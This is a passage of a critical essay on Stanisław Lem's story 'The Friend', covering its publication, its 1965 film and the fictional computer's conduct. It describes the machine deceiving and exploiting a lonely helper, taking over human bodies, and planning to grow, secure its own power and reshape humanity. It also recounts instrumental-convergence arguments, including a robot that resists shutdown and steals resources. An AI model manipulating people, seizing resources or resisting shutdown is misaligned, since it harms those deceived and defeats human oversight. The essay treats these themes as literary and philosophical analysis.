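# Stanisław Lem's "The Friend" (Przyjaciel, 1959) as an early story of AI manipulation

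## The story, its publication and its 1965 film

"The Friend" ("Przyjaciel") is a long short story by the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), first published in 1959 in the collection *Inwazja z Aldebarana* ("Invasion from Aldebaran"). A Czech translation appeared in *Invaze z Aldebaranu* (1961), but an English one did not appear until 2021. The story is about a giant computer that gets what it needs by manipulation, which here means getting people to act by misleading them or exploiting their needs rather than by giving them reasons they could check.

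The unnamed narrator is the youngest member of a short-wave radio club. A timid, shabby man called Harden asks him for wire, then for help building an apparatus, the conjugator, for a friend he will not name. The narrator comes to dislike this friend and secretly solders the last joints with Wood's metal, an alloy that melts in hot tea. He then traces the friend to an office tower. The friend is a giant electronic brain owned by the firm Harden works for. That evening the narrator follows Harden into the cellar. The machine, connected to Harden through the conjugator, uses Harden's body to seize the narrator and connects him to itself too. For a time he thinks the machine's thoughts and shares its plans for humanity. Then the joints melt. The machine kills Harden and loses its hold on the narrator, who breaks out into the street and watches the tower burn. He thinks the machine started the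 fire itself once it understood that it had lost.

The machine befriends Harden, a lonely man already on the firm's staff, and recruits the narrator, a young radio amateur, through him. Short summaries often say incorrectly that it befriends the narrator and seizes communication networks. The narrator never warms to Harden's friend. He thinks the friend is exploiting Harden, and tells Harden over the noise of a bus that he needs nothing from this friend, whoever he is. The machine does not address the narrator directly until the last minutes, when it howls pleas and promises at him in the cellar. Asymptote's *Irreconcilable Truths of Our Evolution* (2021), a review of the English edition, correctly describes the boy as getting caught up in Harden's mission.

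Nothing in the text shows the machine taking over the telephone system or any other. It has a loudspeaker in its cellar, and Harden can telephone it. He does so once, from a forgotten coin telephone in the club's corridor, and hears a loud buzzing. While joined to the machine, the narrator sees its followers clash with their opponents, but those clashes are moves in a strategic game that it plays through in its own calculations. The mistaken idea that it takes over networks changes what kind of story this is, because Lem's machine gets out of its building through a person.

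### Publication and translations

Wydawnictwo Literackie, a literary publishing house in Kraków, published the collection in 1959. Records of the edition differ on its details but not on the year. Lemopedia's *Invasion from Aldebaran Polish WL 1959*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of Lem's work, describes a 304-page softcover with a cover by the artist Daniel Mróz and a print run of 10,250 copies. ISFDB's *Inwazja z Aldebarana*, a page of notes in a database of speculative fiction, mentions a private collector's entry that lists 308 pages, a cloth binding and 10,000 copies.

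The book holds nine stories, in this order: "Inwazja" ("The Invasion"), "Przyjaciel", "Test", "Patrol", "Albatros", "Exodus", the title story, "Ciemność i pleśń" ("Darkness and Mildew") and "Młot" ("The Hammer"). "Test", "Patrol" and "Albatros" are about Pirx, a dreamy space cadet who became one of Lem's best-known heroes. "The Friend" follows "The Invasion", in which glassy, pear-shaped organisms fall to Earth and form white likenesses of the people and animals that died around them. The scientists can explain the chemistry but cannot give reporters any purpose for it. "The Friend" is also about something non-human, but its narrator gets inside it.

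No record has turned up of a magazine printing the story before it appeared in a book. Author Wars' *Przyjaciel*, a bibliographic listing, gives five Polish editions, all of them collections. Such a listing could easily miss a weekly or a newspaper, so the first collection is best described as the earliest known printing. The four later collections are *Ratujmy kosmos i inne opowiadania* ("Let Us Save the Cosmos and Other Stories"), *Opowiadania* ("Stories") and *Opowiadania wybrane* ("Selected Stories"), all three again from Wydawnictwo Literackie, and *Pożytek ze smoka i inne opowiadania* ("The Use of a Dragon and Other Stories"), from the publisher Verba.

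Jaroslav Simonides translated the story into Czech, and the Prague house Mladá fronta published the translation with an afterword by František Jungwirth. Irmtraud Zimmermann-Göllheim translated the story into German. BookBrainz lists the German version, *Der Freund*, in a 1976 paperback of Lem's stories, *Nacht und Schimmel*.

Antonia Lloyd-Jones's English translation of "The Friend" appeared in 2021, 62 years after the original, in *The Truth and Other Stories* from MIT Press. Penguin Random House's *The Truth and Other Stories* dates the hardcover to 14 September 2021 and the paperback to 13 September 2022, and lists the American novelist Kim Stanley Robinson as the writer of the foreword. The volume collects stories from across Lem's career, dated 1956 to 1993 in SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*. "The Friend" is fourth of twelve in the contents list of Texas A&M University Libraries'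 *The truth and other stories*, which includes five of the nine stories from the 1959 collection. The Pirx stories had been translated into English long before, in volumes of their own, which may partly explain why the rest of the 1959 collection stayed so little known outside Poland and its neighbours.

### What a reader in 1959 brought to it

Lem was already famous in Poland by 1959. According to Jarzębski's *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (1977), he had published three science-fiction books before the political thaw of 1956, and two of them, the novels *The Astronauts* (1951) and *The Magellan Nebula* (1955), were so popular that they became required reading in Polish schools. Both novels are about space travel, and SF Encyclopedia considers them limited by socialist realism, the approved style of the time, and utopian to the point of naivety. "The Friend" is not utopian. Its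 hero looks after a club room without pay, and Harden has sold his pipes and pictures to buy radio valves.

Newspapers in the 1950s called any large computer an electronic brain, but few people had seen one. Poland's first usable digital computer, the XYZ, began operating in Warsaw only in 1958. Machines of that generation filled rooms, ran on thousands of glass valves that gave off heat and burned out, and belonged to armies, universities and a few large companies. Asymptote compares people's distance from these machines to their distance from extraterrestrials, since a small number of scientists could make an informed guess at what meeting a mechanical brain would be like, while for everyone else it was fantasy.

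Lem modelled the story's machines on real ones but enlarged them. His narrator looks up the firm in a trade directory and finds that it hires out electronic brains by the hour or by the job for calculation, translation and any other work that can be expressed mathematically. Seven of them stand in the tower on Wilson Square. In three years they have translated 50,000 scientific books and solved 176,000 problems, about 160 a day, for government atomic and strategic research and for banks and industrial companies at home and abroad. The firm promises to solve any problem that can be solved. It is also building a larger machine, the most powerful in the country, which is on trial runs, and already takes telephone bookings for it.

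The translation service had some basis in fact, since a public demonstration in New York in 1954 had shown a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences into English. The setting, a city with an underground railway, liveried porters and a private company that rents out computing time, does not resemble the Poland of 1959, and Lem never names the country. In hindsight, the rental business is perhaps the most accurate part of the story. After learning who the friend must be, the narrator takes a heap of books on the circuits of electronic brains to a library desk, but he gives up within ten minutes and thinks psychology might have been more use.

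Cybernetics gave people a reason to take such a machine seriously as a mind. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, defining it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly, and a person reaching for a glass uses sight to correct the hand's path. The same mathematics describes both. If nerves and circuits are two ways of building the same kind of system, a machine might in principle think, and someone might even wire the two together. Soviet ideologists had denounced cybernetics as bourgeois pseudoscience in the early 1950s. By the second half of the decade the ban was weakening, and in Poland after the thaw an author could write about the subject openly.

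Lem did so at book length in *Dialogi* ("Dialogues", 1957), a series of philosophical conversations between Hylas and Philonous, characters borrowed from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. Critics have mostly focused on the last dialogue, which uses the vocabulary of cybernetics to criticise a centrally steered political system. Owczarek (2018), in *Rozważania o filozofii umysłu na podstawie Dialogów Stanisława Lema*, argues that this reading misses another of Lem's aims, which was to work out whether, and under what conditions, a human consciousness could be transplanted into an electronic brain.

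"The Friend" followed two years later and seems to take up both concerns. The machine means to steer humankind from one centre. The conjugator connects a human nervous system to an electronic one, but unlike in *Dialogi*, the person stays in his body and the machine absorbs what is in his head. The narrator works out the device's purpose from its name, in a passage that Asymptote quotes from Lloyd-Jones's translation: "Coniugo, coniugare—to join, to connect". He still cannot say what Harden wants to join, or to what, though a reader who knew *Dialogi* would have had some idea.

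Short-wave radio was the more ordinary part of the story's technology. Short waves bounce off the upper atmosphere, so an amateur with a home-made transmitter can talk to someone on another continent. The two then exchange QSL cards, which are postcards that confirm the contact. In the story, these cards cover the damp patches on the walls of the narrator's club. Because amateurs built their own equipment, a club also had solder, spare parts and people who could read a circuit diagram, and Harden comes to the narrator's club for this help.

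Lem assumes some interest in radio work and explains the rest as he goes. One of his jokes depends on the word for a screen, which in radio work means a metal partition that shields one component from the field of another. Harden has drawn the plan from someone else's instructions, and wherever the circuit needs a screen he has carefully drawn a lampshade. The Wood's metal comes from an earlier joke at the club. A prankster had slipped it to Egger, the instructor, in place of solder, and about an hour after Egger switched on his finished set, the joints melted and it broke down. The leftover sticks are still in a drawer when the narrator decides to play the same trick on Harden's friend.

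### The television film of 1965

In 1965, Marek Nowicki and Jerzy Stawicki turned the story into a short black-and-white film for Polish television. They seem to have divided the work loosely. *Przyjaciel*, an entry in Fototeka, the national film archive's photograph collection, credits both as directors, while Masaryk University's *Jerzy Stawicki* lists Stawicki as director, writer and cameraman. Gdynia Film Festival's *The Friend* credits both as co-writers, gives a running time of 18 minutes and lists four actors: Piotr Kurowski, Józef Pieracki, Stanisław Igar and Eliasz Kuziemski.

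The same two men also adapted another Lem story as *Profesor Zazul*, again with Kurowski in the lead. The two films have since been shown together, including in a New York retrospective. Screen Slate's preview, *Stanisław Lem on Film* (2017), called them trifles but praised the bubbling test tubes, blinking lights and spinning disks. Lem complained that Andrei Tarkovsky's *Solaris* was closer to *Crime and Punishment* than to his own novel, according to Culture.pl's *Garnek i trzy łyżki cedzakowe jako stacja kosmiczna*. Culture.pl's *Avatars, Spacemen & Mad Scientists* reports that the only film of his work he later spoke of with sympathy was Andrzej Wajda's *Roly Poly* (1968).

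Nowicki and Stawicki changed the story considerably. Their hero is Ijon Tichy, the space traveller of Lem's comic *Star Diaries*. In the film he is a professor who discovers that the powerful electronic brain he works with has begun to falsify his research results. He has to uncover a plot involving a naive and lonely mechanic before it is too late. The mechanic takes Harden's place and may have kept his name, since one online cast list, *The Friend*, has Pieracki playing a character called Harden. The list also includes a man at an airport and a laboratory specialist, but neither it nor the festival's synopsis mentions a boy from a radio club.

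The film's change of hero moves the story indoors. Tichy is an expert with the machine in front of him and false figures to check. The narrator of the 1959 story has a childish drawing and a man who will not answer questions, and he has no idea that a computer is involved. The film also makes Harden a mechanic, which matters just as much. In the story, Harden breaks two drill bits before he learns to turn the handle, and the machine needs someone else because he cannot build the conjugator himself.

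## How the machine gets people to work for it

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but most contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, one person gives another reasons and lets him judge them. In coercion, the pressure is so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power alongside persuasion, coercion and physical force, and describes it as a way of getting someone to do what he was not at first inclined to do.

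The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, trickery, or pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice, while defining it as pressure makes Iago's lies to Othello hard to include. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Critics reply that this does not explain what the two methods have in common, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, suggests that no definition will work. Rudinow's definition still suits "The Friend" well because it is close to the plain sense of misleading people or exploiting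 their needs, both of which happen often in the story.

Direct control acts on a person's body or brain without waiting for him to decide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an extreme form called global manipulation, which reprograms all or most of someone's mental states, for example by engineering the brain directly. The machine in the story moves from requests for help to a wire in a man's neck in less than two weeks.

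### From a piece of wire to a whole apparatus

The narrator has been the club's assistant for two weeks when Harden first appears. He is on duty three afternoons a week, and nobody ever asks him anything. Egger, the instructor, does not trust him with the contents of the desk drawer and has even taken the writing paper home. Harden knocks, although the door is always open, and marvels that someone so young holds such a responsible post. His clumsy flattery gets on the narrator's nerves.

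Then Harden asks to borrow some wire and a dozen or so banana plugs, which are small electrical connectors, for a friend who has no money. The narrator points out that any electrical shop sells them, but he cuts about twenty metres from an old coil of his own and takes the plugs from the club's supply, which is meant for members. He says he was curious and felt sorry for the man.

Harden brings everything back the following Monday in a neat white parcel. Now he wants only five minutes and nothing material, but this turns into a request to assemble an apparatus from a sketch. On Wednesday he arrives with two bags of components and goes home three more times for the rest. On Thursday he asks for a gramophone record, and the narrator offers to tape the music from the radio instead. The Monday after that, he needs help carrying the finished apparatus across the city. Social psychologists later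 named this pattern the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a large one. Each step here also looks reasonable given the one before, so the narrator can hardly refuse to carry the apparatus once he has built it.

The narrator may have been chosen in advance. Harden lives in the same street, at number 8, and admits to knowing him by sight, then hastily explains that he had some business near the club. The narrator thinks there are too many coincidences, but Lem never settles the matter, and Harden may simply have remembered a local boy who knew about radios.

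Harden asks for stronger promises as his requests grow. On the first Monday, he asks the narrator to promise to tell nobody, and has him lock the door before showing him the sketch. On Wednesday the narrator plans to slip out to the lavatory and draw the circuit from memory. Harden blocks his way and demands that he swear never to copy it. The narrator protests that it is undignified to make him work like a blind machine or a robot, which is ironic on a second reading because the work is for a machine. Harden, close to tears, presses the narrator's hand to his own heart, and the narrator swears. Harden also takes away the key to the cupboard where they keep the half-built apparatus.

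All of this pressure is in the open. The narrator sees that he is losing, says so, and gives in anyway, so defining manipulation as hidden influence would miss half of what happens to him. But he cannot see who benefits. The oaths also keep him from showing the circuit to anyone who might know more than he does. He remarks afterwards that it is a pity Harden did not find someone less honest, since the fate of the world might have been different.

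### What each of them knows

The sketch is a maze of numbered squares joined by lines, with coils and capacitors drawn as they look in real life, as a five-year-old might draw them. The narrator recognises the type numbers of eight valves and something that could be part of an amplifier. The sketch also has Greek letters, notes on what to make the panel from, and a requirement for a 500-volt supply. He can tell the circuit is not a receiver and soon suspects it is only part of something much larger.

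When the narrator studies the sketch on Wednesday, he finds connections that make no sense to him. He explains to Harden that the circuit, if built as drawn, will short and destroy the valves. Harden is horrified. He snatches up the sketch, runs off into the city, and comes back after dark, out of breath but calm. He reports that the narrator is not mistaken, but that the friend has allowed for all that and everything should stay as it is.

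The narrator concludes that the faulty connections are false leads, put there to hide how the apparatus works. He is most troubled that Harden plainly knew nothing about them, and infers that the friend must be deceiving Harden too. He may be wrong about the circuit, since the conjugator works when the machine switches it on, and a connection that looks absurd to a radio amateur might be correct in a device no amateur has seen. But he is right about Harden's position. Harden carries messages he cannot understand and has to run back for the answer when a question comes up.

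Harden knows who the friend is but cannot read a circuit, and when he lets slip the word "conjugator" he says he does not know exactly what it is for. The narrator can read a circuit but does not know whom he is working for. Only the machine knows both. Dividing the knowledge this way protects the secret well, but it leaves nobody in the workshop who could check the narrator's work for the machine, and his sabotage with the soft solder goes unnoticed.

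The arrangement also makes it hard to say who is manipulating the narrator. By one definition, from the philosopher Claudia Mills and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Harden hides a great deal, but he doesn't know his reasons are bad. He believes the cause is good, and his sincerity persuades the narrator, who keeps noticing how badly Harden lies and trusts him because of it, whereas a more capable agent would have frightened him off.

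### The blind inventor

The narrator is observant and collects nearly all the evidence he needs, but it doesn't occur to him that the friend might not be a person. After the second visit he writes everything he knows on scraps of paper and tries to arrange them. He considers a spy, an inventor, and radio contact with scientists on another planet, as in H. G. Wells's story "The Crystal Egg". He rejects madness partly because Harden is too methodical and partly because it is what Egger would say.

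In bed that night, it suddenly seems obvious to him that the friend is a blind electrical engineer, very old and completely paralysed, who lies in the dark inventing strange devices. This would explain why the friend cannot come to the club, why he cannot correct a drawing, and why he depends on a helper who knows nothing about electronics. It also makes the friend someone to pity.

One corner of the sketch troubles the narrator. It shows a high-frequency filter, a circuit that passes some signals and blocks others, connected in a way he has never seen and finds extremely clever. Harden says he only drew what his friend told him to. The narrator calls it the work of a genius, and fits it into his theory by deciding that the old man is a half-mad genius.

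The gelatine is harder to explain. On his way out, Harden asks where he can buy it in dry sheets, and the narrator imagines an enormous aspic. He wonders whether the question was a decoy, but cannot believe Harden capable of one. He briefly suspects that the friend scripted the whole conversation, including the slips of the tongue, then dismisses this as impossible. A week later he sees the gelatine in a row of glass dishes in the cellar, swollen and cloudy under damp cotton wool, with hair-thin dark threads running through it. Even after he has found the tower, he still wonders who was supposed to eat it. The gelatine pads probably join the conjugator's wires to a human body, since he feels something cold and slimy on his neck when the machine finally connects him.

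Harden's request for a piece of music is a strong clue that his friend is a machine, but the narrator misses it. Harden wants the Adagio, opus 8, by a modern composer called Dahlen-Gorski. The radio will broadcast it the next day at 12.40, but the friend will be working then, which rules out the idea that he is a paralysed old man. The narrator offers a tape, though he cannot lend his recorder because he has built it into a larger set. Harden is downcast, then suddenly delighted, and says the tape alone will do because his friend does not need a recorder. He breaks off mid-word and claims, unconvincingly, that the friend has one after all. The narrator reads everything he can find in the technical library on playing back tapes, but still cannot explain what Harden said. Computers of the 1950s already stored data on magnetic tape, so a reader who knew that had a fair chance of identifying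 the friend as a machine before the narrator did.

### The question in the cellar

Before they can move the finished apparatus, Harden has to ask permission by telephone. The narrator pulls himself up to a ventilation grille and hears Harden plead, vouch for something and promise to come back alone. Then Harden agrees to do everything exactly as told, asks the other party not to speak, and repeats a phrase about power over the world.

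Harden and the narrator set out in thick fog, travelling by bus, underground and then on foot, with the long white parcel slung between them. Harden seems to be taking detours. For the last stretch, he asks the narrator to walk backwards so that he can't see where they are going. The narrator is fond of Harden by now, which makes him all the more irritated by "the cult of the 'friend' he nurtured" (Lloyd-Jones's translation, quoted in Asymptote). He agrees to walk backwards, but he has brought chalk and marks two crosses on the roof of a shed they pass.

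At the bottom of some stone steps, the narrator hears a deep hum with a faint tune running through it. The tune stops when Harden opens an iron door. Behind the door is a concrete cellar with a table, some tools and a transformer. There is nowhere to hide, but the narrator feels that someone is watching him. Harden talks too loudly and finds excuses to stay. Then he asks what the narrator would do if he had unlimited power, and begs him to answer as though the wish could come true at once. Harden's face shows both rapture and terror. The narrator says that he would try to do something, then that he does not know. "Good," Harden whispers, and hurries him out.

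At the bus stop Harden starts to explain that the narrator has undergone a certain something, and breaks off. The missing word is presumably "test". The narrator is sure that Harden did not invent the question, and the telephone call supports him. The machine may have been looking for an ambition that it could satisfy or would have to guard against. If so, the boy's answer was no help, because he names no wish. He had already told Harden over tea that he wanted to owe everything in life to himself alone. Promises of the friend's gratitude do not move him either. He has done all this work for Harden, and when Harden asked whether he would record the Adagio for his friend, he snapped that he would record it for Harden.

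The friend's precautions fail because the narrator memorises the serial number on the transformer's brass plate, F 43017, while Harden waits for his answer. That night he wakes from a dream and recognises the tune in the cellar as the opening of the Adagio. In the morning he asks a technician at an electrical firm to telephone the city's electricity company and find out where the transformer is, saying that he has a bet on it. It is at the headquarters of the computing firm on Wilson Square. He looks the firm up, walks there and finds a glittering eleven-storey building with fountains in front. A clerk confirms that a Mr Harden works there.

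The narrator feels crushed, as though something disgusting had happened to him. By the fountain he realises that he had known it all for some time without recognising it. He reasons that while the machine calculated and translated for its customers, it also watched everyone who came near, until it picked out one person to trust. He nearly shouts a warning to the people in the square, but he imagines Egger explaining that the boy has read too many fantastic stories. For a while he convinces himself that Harden is a lonely crank who made it all up, but that doesn't explain who played the Adagio on the transformer.

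### Why Harden serves

Di Filippo (2021), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews Stanisław Lem’s The Truth and Other Stories*, calls Harden a "nebbish", a timid, rather unsuccessful nobody. The description is fair, although Di Filippo also credits him with building the device, which he cannot do. Harden is over forty, lost his parents early and had to earn his own living before he was thirteen. He lives in a small room on the fourth floor at the back of a tenement. When the narrator comes to tea, he sees tobacco tins but no pipes, and pale squares on the wall that magazine pictures do not quite cover, and realises where the money for the components came from. The caretaker has already told him that Harden works late, sometimes stays out all night, and has not paid his latest rent.

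Harden never asks for anything for himself. The rewards he mentions are for the narrator, who he says will soon see an extraordinary change for the better, and for the whole world. The talk of power over the world gives some support to reading him as a man who betrays humanity because a machine has let him feel like its master. But he comes closest to explaining himself at the bus stop, where he says that he had lived so much alone, and then it turned out that he, of all people, was the first, and that he could be useful.

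Being useful seems to matter most to Harden. A powerful benefactor might have made him grateful or suspicious, but he believes his friend is poor and desperate, and that the friend's life depends on some wire and a few valves. He is ashamed to beg for himself but will beg for someone worse off. Whenever the narrator criticises the friend, Harden pleads that the friend is suspicious only because his situation is so hard. Because he believes this, he can see every demand as another chance to be kind and excuse every deception. He later tells the narrator that whatever he concealed or lied about, he did not do it for his own sake.

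Lem does not show how the machine won Harden over. Their early conversations take place offstage, so the reader cannot tell how much of what Harden believes is a lie he was told and how much he came up with himself. The machine's need for him is partly real, because it cannot build the conjugator without human hands and it is lonely. When the narrator later shares its thoughts, he finds its memory of a time before it had revealed itself to anyone, when it was the loneliest of all creatures and music was its only refuge. Its request for the Adagio is therefore probably sincere, especially since the request does not help build the apparatus and risks exposing the secret.

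Both Harden and the machine are lonely, and their friendship is not simply an act, but the machine still exploits him. It lets him sell everything he owns, keeps him ignorant of what he is helping to build, and sends him out to beg and swear oaths for it. Nothing it does in the story shows concern for what becomes of him. Its loneliness gives it a reason to want Harden near, but not to treat him well. Asymptote argues that the real chance of friendship is between Harden and the narrator, and that the connecting machine keeps getting in the way. Harden's behaviour on the last afternoon supports this.

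### The second afternoon in Harden's room

The narrator arrives just before four on the Tuesday with angry speeches ready, but forgets them when he sees Harden, who seems to have aged overnight. Harden is stooped and hollow-cheeked, with swollen eyelids and a bandage around his neck, and his hands shake so much that he spills half the tea. He says that it is all quite different from what he had thought, and that they must not meet again. He adds that the narrator is young and should forget both him and his address.

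The night before, Harden had shouted after the narrator's bus, telling him to be sure to come. He had also promised that the narrator would soon understand everything, which suggests a plan to bring the boy in. Now he is sending him away, probably the first time he has acted against the machine's wishes. Di Filippo compares the story to H. P. Lovecraft's "The Whisperer in Darkness", in which a letter in a friend's name lures Lovecraft's narrator to a farmhouse where something else has taken the friend's place. Harden, by contrast, tries to keep his visitor away, even though he already has the machine's marks on him.

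When the narrator hints that he knows more than Harden thinks, Harden begs him not to go on, but cannot say why. The narrator accuses him of wanting to run and report it. Harden answers that he will tell nothing, but that the friend will find out anyway. He can no longer choose to leave something out, as an ordinary messenger could, because the conjugator gives the machine access to what is in his head.

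He is still partly loyal to the machine. He says the friend is a different being from the one he imagined, and more powerful, but not evil. He would hardly be warning anyone if the machine had rewritten his mind, or still defending it if he had freely changed his opinion of it.

A saucer falls to the floor, they both bend to pick it up, and the bandage on Harden's neck slips. The skin underneath is blue, swollen and thickly dotted with dried blood, as if pricked all over with a needle. Until now the machine has worked on Harden through his loneliness and pity. Now it has access to his body and no longer needs his consent. Harden pulls the bandage up with both hands and says in a flat voice that he burned himself in the kitchen. The narrator backs towards the door. Harden catches up with him and asks for one last oath, but the narrator tears himself free and runs down the stairs. He says he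 understands only that he has to get Harden out.

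## What the machine wants and why it fails

After running from Harden's room on the Tuesday, the narrator wanders until dusk. He sees that Harden's light is still on and goes ahead to Wilson Square alone, where he finds the cellar door again and waits beside it in the dark. Some time after eight, Harden arrives, dragging a bundle that clanks like metal wrapped in rags. The narrator follows him down the steps. While Harden goes back to lock the outer door, the narrator squeezes in behind the transformer's open door.

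### The voice in the cellar

A slow, deep voice speaks to Harden from near the ceiling. It asks whether he is alone and whether "he" is coming, presumably meaning the narrator. Harden says no and begins to explain, but the voice tells him it will learn the rest when he becomes part of it. It then makes him give up the key to the iron door, which he has just locked from the inside. The machine switches off the current, Harden lays the key on a bare copper bar inside the transformer, and the current comes back on. Anyone who reaches for the key with a bare hand risks electrocution.

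Next the voice asks who is there. Lem does not explain how it knows someone is there, though the question comes just after the current returns, when the narrator is pressed against the transformer. Harden pulls the transformer door aside, comes face to face with the boy, and calmly answers that nobody is there.

Harden knows the lie cannot last long, because the machine will read his mind as soon as it connects to him. It asks whether he has betrayed it and orders him to come and join. Harden points out the key to the narrator, then goes to the table and starts to unwind the bandage from his neck. He shouts "Quick!", and the narrator cannot tell whom he means. Harden is most likely urging the narrator on in the last few seconds when Harden can still choose what to say.

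The narrator knocks the key off the bar with a piece of porcelain tube. The flash briefly blinds him, and the key jams in the lock. Harden's voice shouts at him to stop. A thin black wire now trails from Harden, who leaps at the narrator and drags him to the table with more than human strength. The narrator punches him in the face, but Harden's face stays calm and does not turn away. Something cold and slimy touches the narrator's neck. He hears his own scream receding, and mid-sentence the "I" of the story becomes the machine.

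The pages that follow are the best evidence of what the machine wants. Everything else it says is meant to get something from a listener, but here it is only thinking. The evidence is second-hand because the narrator has to put the machine's thoughts into words afterwards, and he warns that human language cannot express several ideas at once.

### A plan to perfect humanity

The machine is playing a strategic game against the set of all possible people, which it calls "so-called humanity". It simulates the moves of both sides, speeding up until one second covers a year. When its first followers begin to clash with their opponents, it goes back a step and pauses the simulation for a few millionths of a second to think.

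The machine reasons that the right strategy would be easy to choose if it wanted to get rid of people, but it decides to perfect them instead. It will destroy people only where it has to, to avoid wasted effort rather than out of pity.

The machine defines a perfect humanity as a whole that uses the planet's matter and energy economically and is safe from any individual spontaneity that could disturb the harmony of mass processes. Most of this definition would also fit a well-run power grid, because it leaves out what people want and how their lives feel to them.

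The machine knows from earlier experiments that it is too small to hold a complete model of this ideal, and a rough calculation shows that it must grow at least fourteenfold. It also depends on outside electricity, so it plans to use a human link, a person who will surround it with units that can free it from that supply. Meanwhile it drafts proclamations to issue at the right time. It has already set the two bodies in the cellar to assembling a thermal unit, giving their hands about as much attention as a philosopher gives to a finger resting on a lever. The unit may be the first of these power sources, and the machine wants it finished within an hour.

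Then it finds that people's reactions are not fully predictable, and that they might defend themselves against perfection so desperately that they destroy themselves. The machine is pleased because the problem is now harder: it has to protect people as well as itself from destruction.

The machine's memories explain why it welcomes an obstacle, which a planner would not normally do. Before it revealed itself to Harden, it could foresee the solution to any problem as soon as it approached one. It made and destroyed whole mathematical systems in fractions of a second and still felt empty. It longed for a giant that could resist it as an equal. It had fits of rage at the pointlessness of everything it did, and felt like a mountain of dynamite demanding a spark. Humanity is the hardest problem it has found. It says it gave up its freedom for this task, and it already knows the task will not save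 it for long.

The plan fails when the machine considers completing it. Once the machine has grown and holds the complete model, it will have solved the problem, and carrying out the solution among real people would be unimportant and unnecessary. It might still create a human paradise on Earth, but only to turn it into something else later, such as hell. Even then, it could model that sequence too, without carrying it out.

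The machine then considers a larger project, converting the matter around it into more of itself, one galaxy after another, until nothing is left outside it. It laughs silently at the god it would become. It also wonders whether an earlier god of this kind blew itself up, and whether the stars and the living things on their planets came from the debris. In that case the machine would be a stage in a cycle that always ends in an explosion.

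### Ends and means

An agent wants final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help with almost any final goal. The distinction is old, but the argument linking it to dangerous machines came almost half a century after the story. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone deliberately counteracts these tendencies.

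Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a robot that only wants to play chess. It resists being switched off because it couldn't play chess while off. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources so it can play more or better chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some aims are "useful intermediaries to the achievement of almost any final goal", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever else they want. His examples include survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and he notes that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

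Several of the machine's aims fit this account well. It wants to grow fourteenfold to think about a larger problem, and it wants its own power sources so that nobody can stop it by cutting off the current. It would use the human link to get the power sources and, presumably, the proclamations to manage the public. The machine would need most of these things whether it meant to create a paradise or a hell, so a helper assembling the thermal unit could not tell from the work which one he was helping to create.

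The machine's final goal is relief from its emptiness, and perfecting humanity is a means to that. It wants the growth and the power sources in order to perfect humanity, but it chose that task because it was difficult and would lose interest once the difficulty was gone. This reading explains why the machine is glad to find that people are unpredictable, which would make no sense if its final goal were to perfect them.

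The machine is an odd fit for the theory in other ways. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Lem's machine foresees that it will lose interest in perfecting humanity and does nothing to prevent it. Its attitude to survival is also inconsistent, since it plans for its own safety but remembers wanting to explode.

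The difference is clearest in the machine's idea of absorbing galaxies. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet could have a reason to gather resources across the universe, to make better plans and build stronger defences. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to recheck its count. In both cases the expansion serves the original aim, even if absurdly. Lem's machine thinks of absorbing galaxies only after it sees that its aim will run out, and it never says what the extra matter would be for.

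Philosophers still disagree about how much the convergence thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in it, but points out that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is how the machine sees itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that artificial agents will disempower humanity. The story cannot settle this, since its machine seeks power only because Lem wrote it that way.

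### Malice, a bad ideal or no purpose

Malice explains very little of the machine's plan. The machine despises people, whom it sees as small, sticky bodies swarming in stone hives, and later as worms. But it turns down an easy way to get rid of them and takes on the extra task of protecting them from self-destruction, which a machine that hated them would hardly do. Its rage in the monologue is about its own pointlessness, and it kills Harden out of fear.

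The machine's behavior is better explained by a mistaken idea of what is good. It wants to improve humanity, but its definition of improvement leaves out almost everything people value. It predicts that they will fight perfection to the point of destroying themselves, but it treats this as a technical difficulty and never considers that their resistance might be evidence against the ideal. If it had stopped there, the story would be about a well-meaning planner whose plan was terrible.

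This reading has two problems. First, nobody in the story gives the machine its ideal. The firm hires it out to calculate and translate, and it chooses humanity as a project on its own, so no programmer wrote the instruction badly. Second, the machine is indifferent to the result. A machine that cared about perfecting people, however badly it defined perfection, would not consider turning their paradise into hell just to have something to do.

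The monologue as a whole best fits a machine that has power but no purpose. It can do almost anything it thinks of, but nothing it could do matters to it for long. Its bad ideal is still dangerous, because people would suffer under it for as long as the machine stayed interested. But replacing it with a kinder one would not make them safe, because the machine would treat that as a problem to solve too, and would tire of it.

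The reading depends on accepting the machine's claims about its own power. The machine believes it is indestructible, yet it runs on someone else's electricity and relies on two captives for manual work. Its belief that it can solve everything may be just as exaggerated.

### The soft solder

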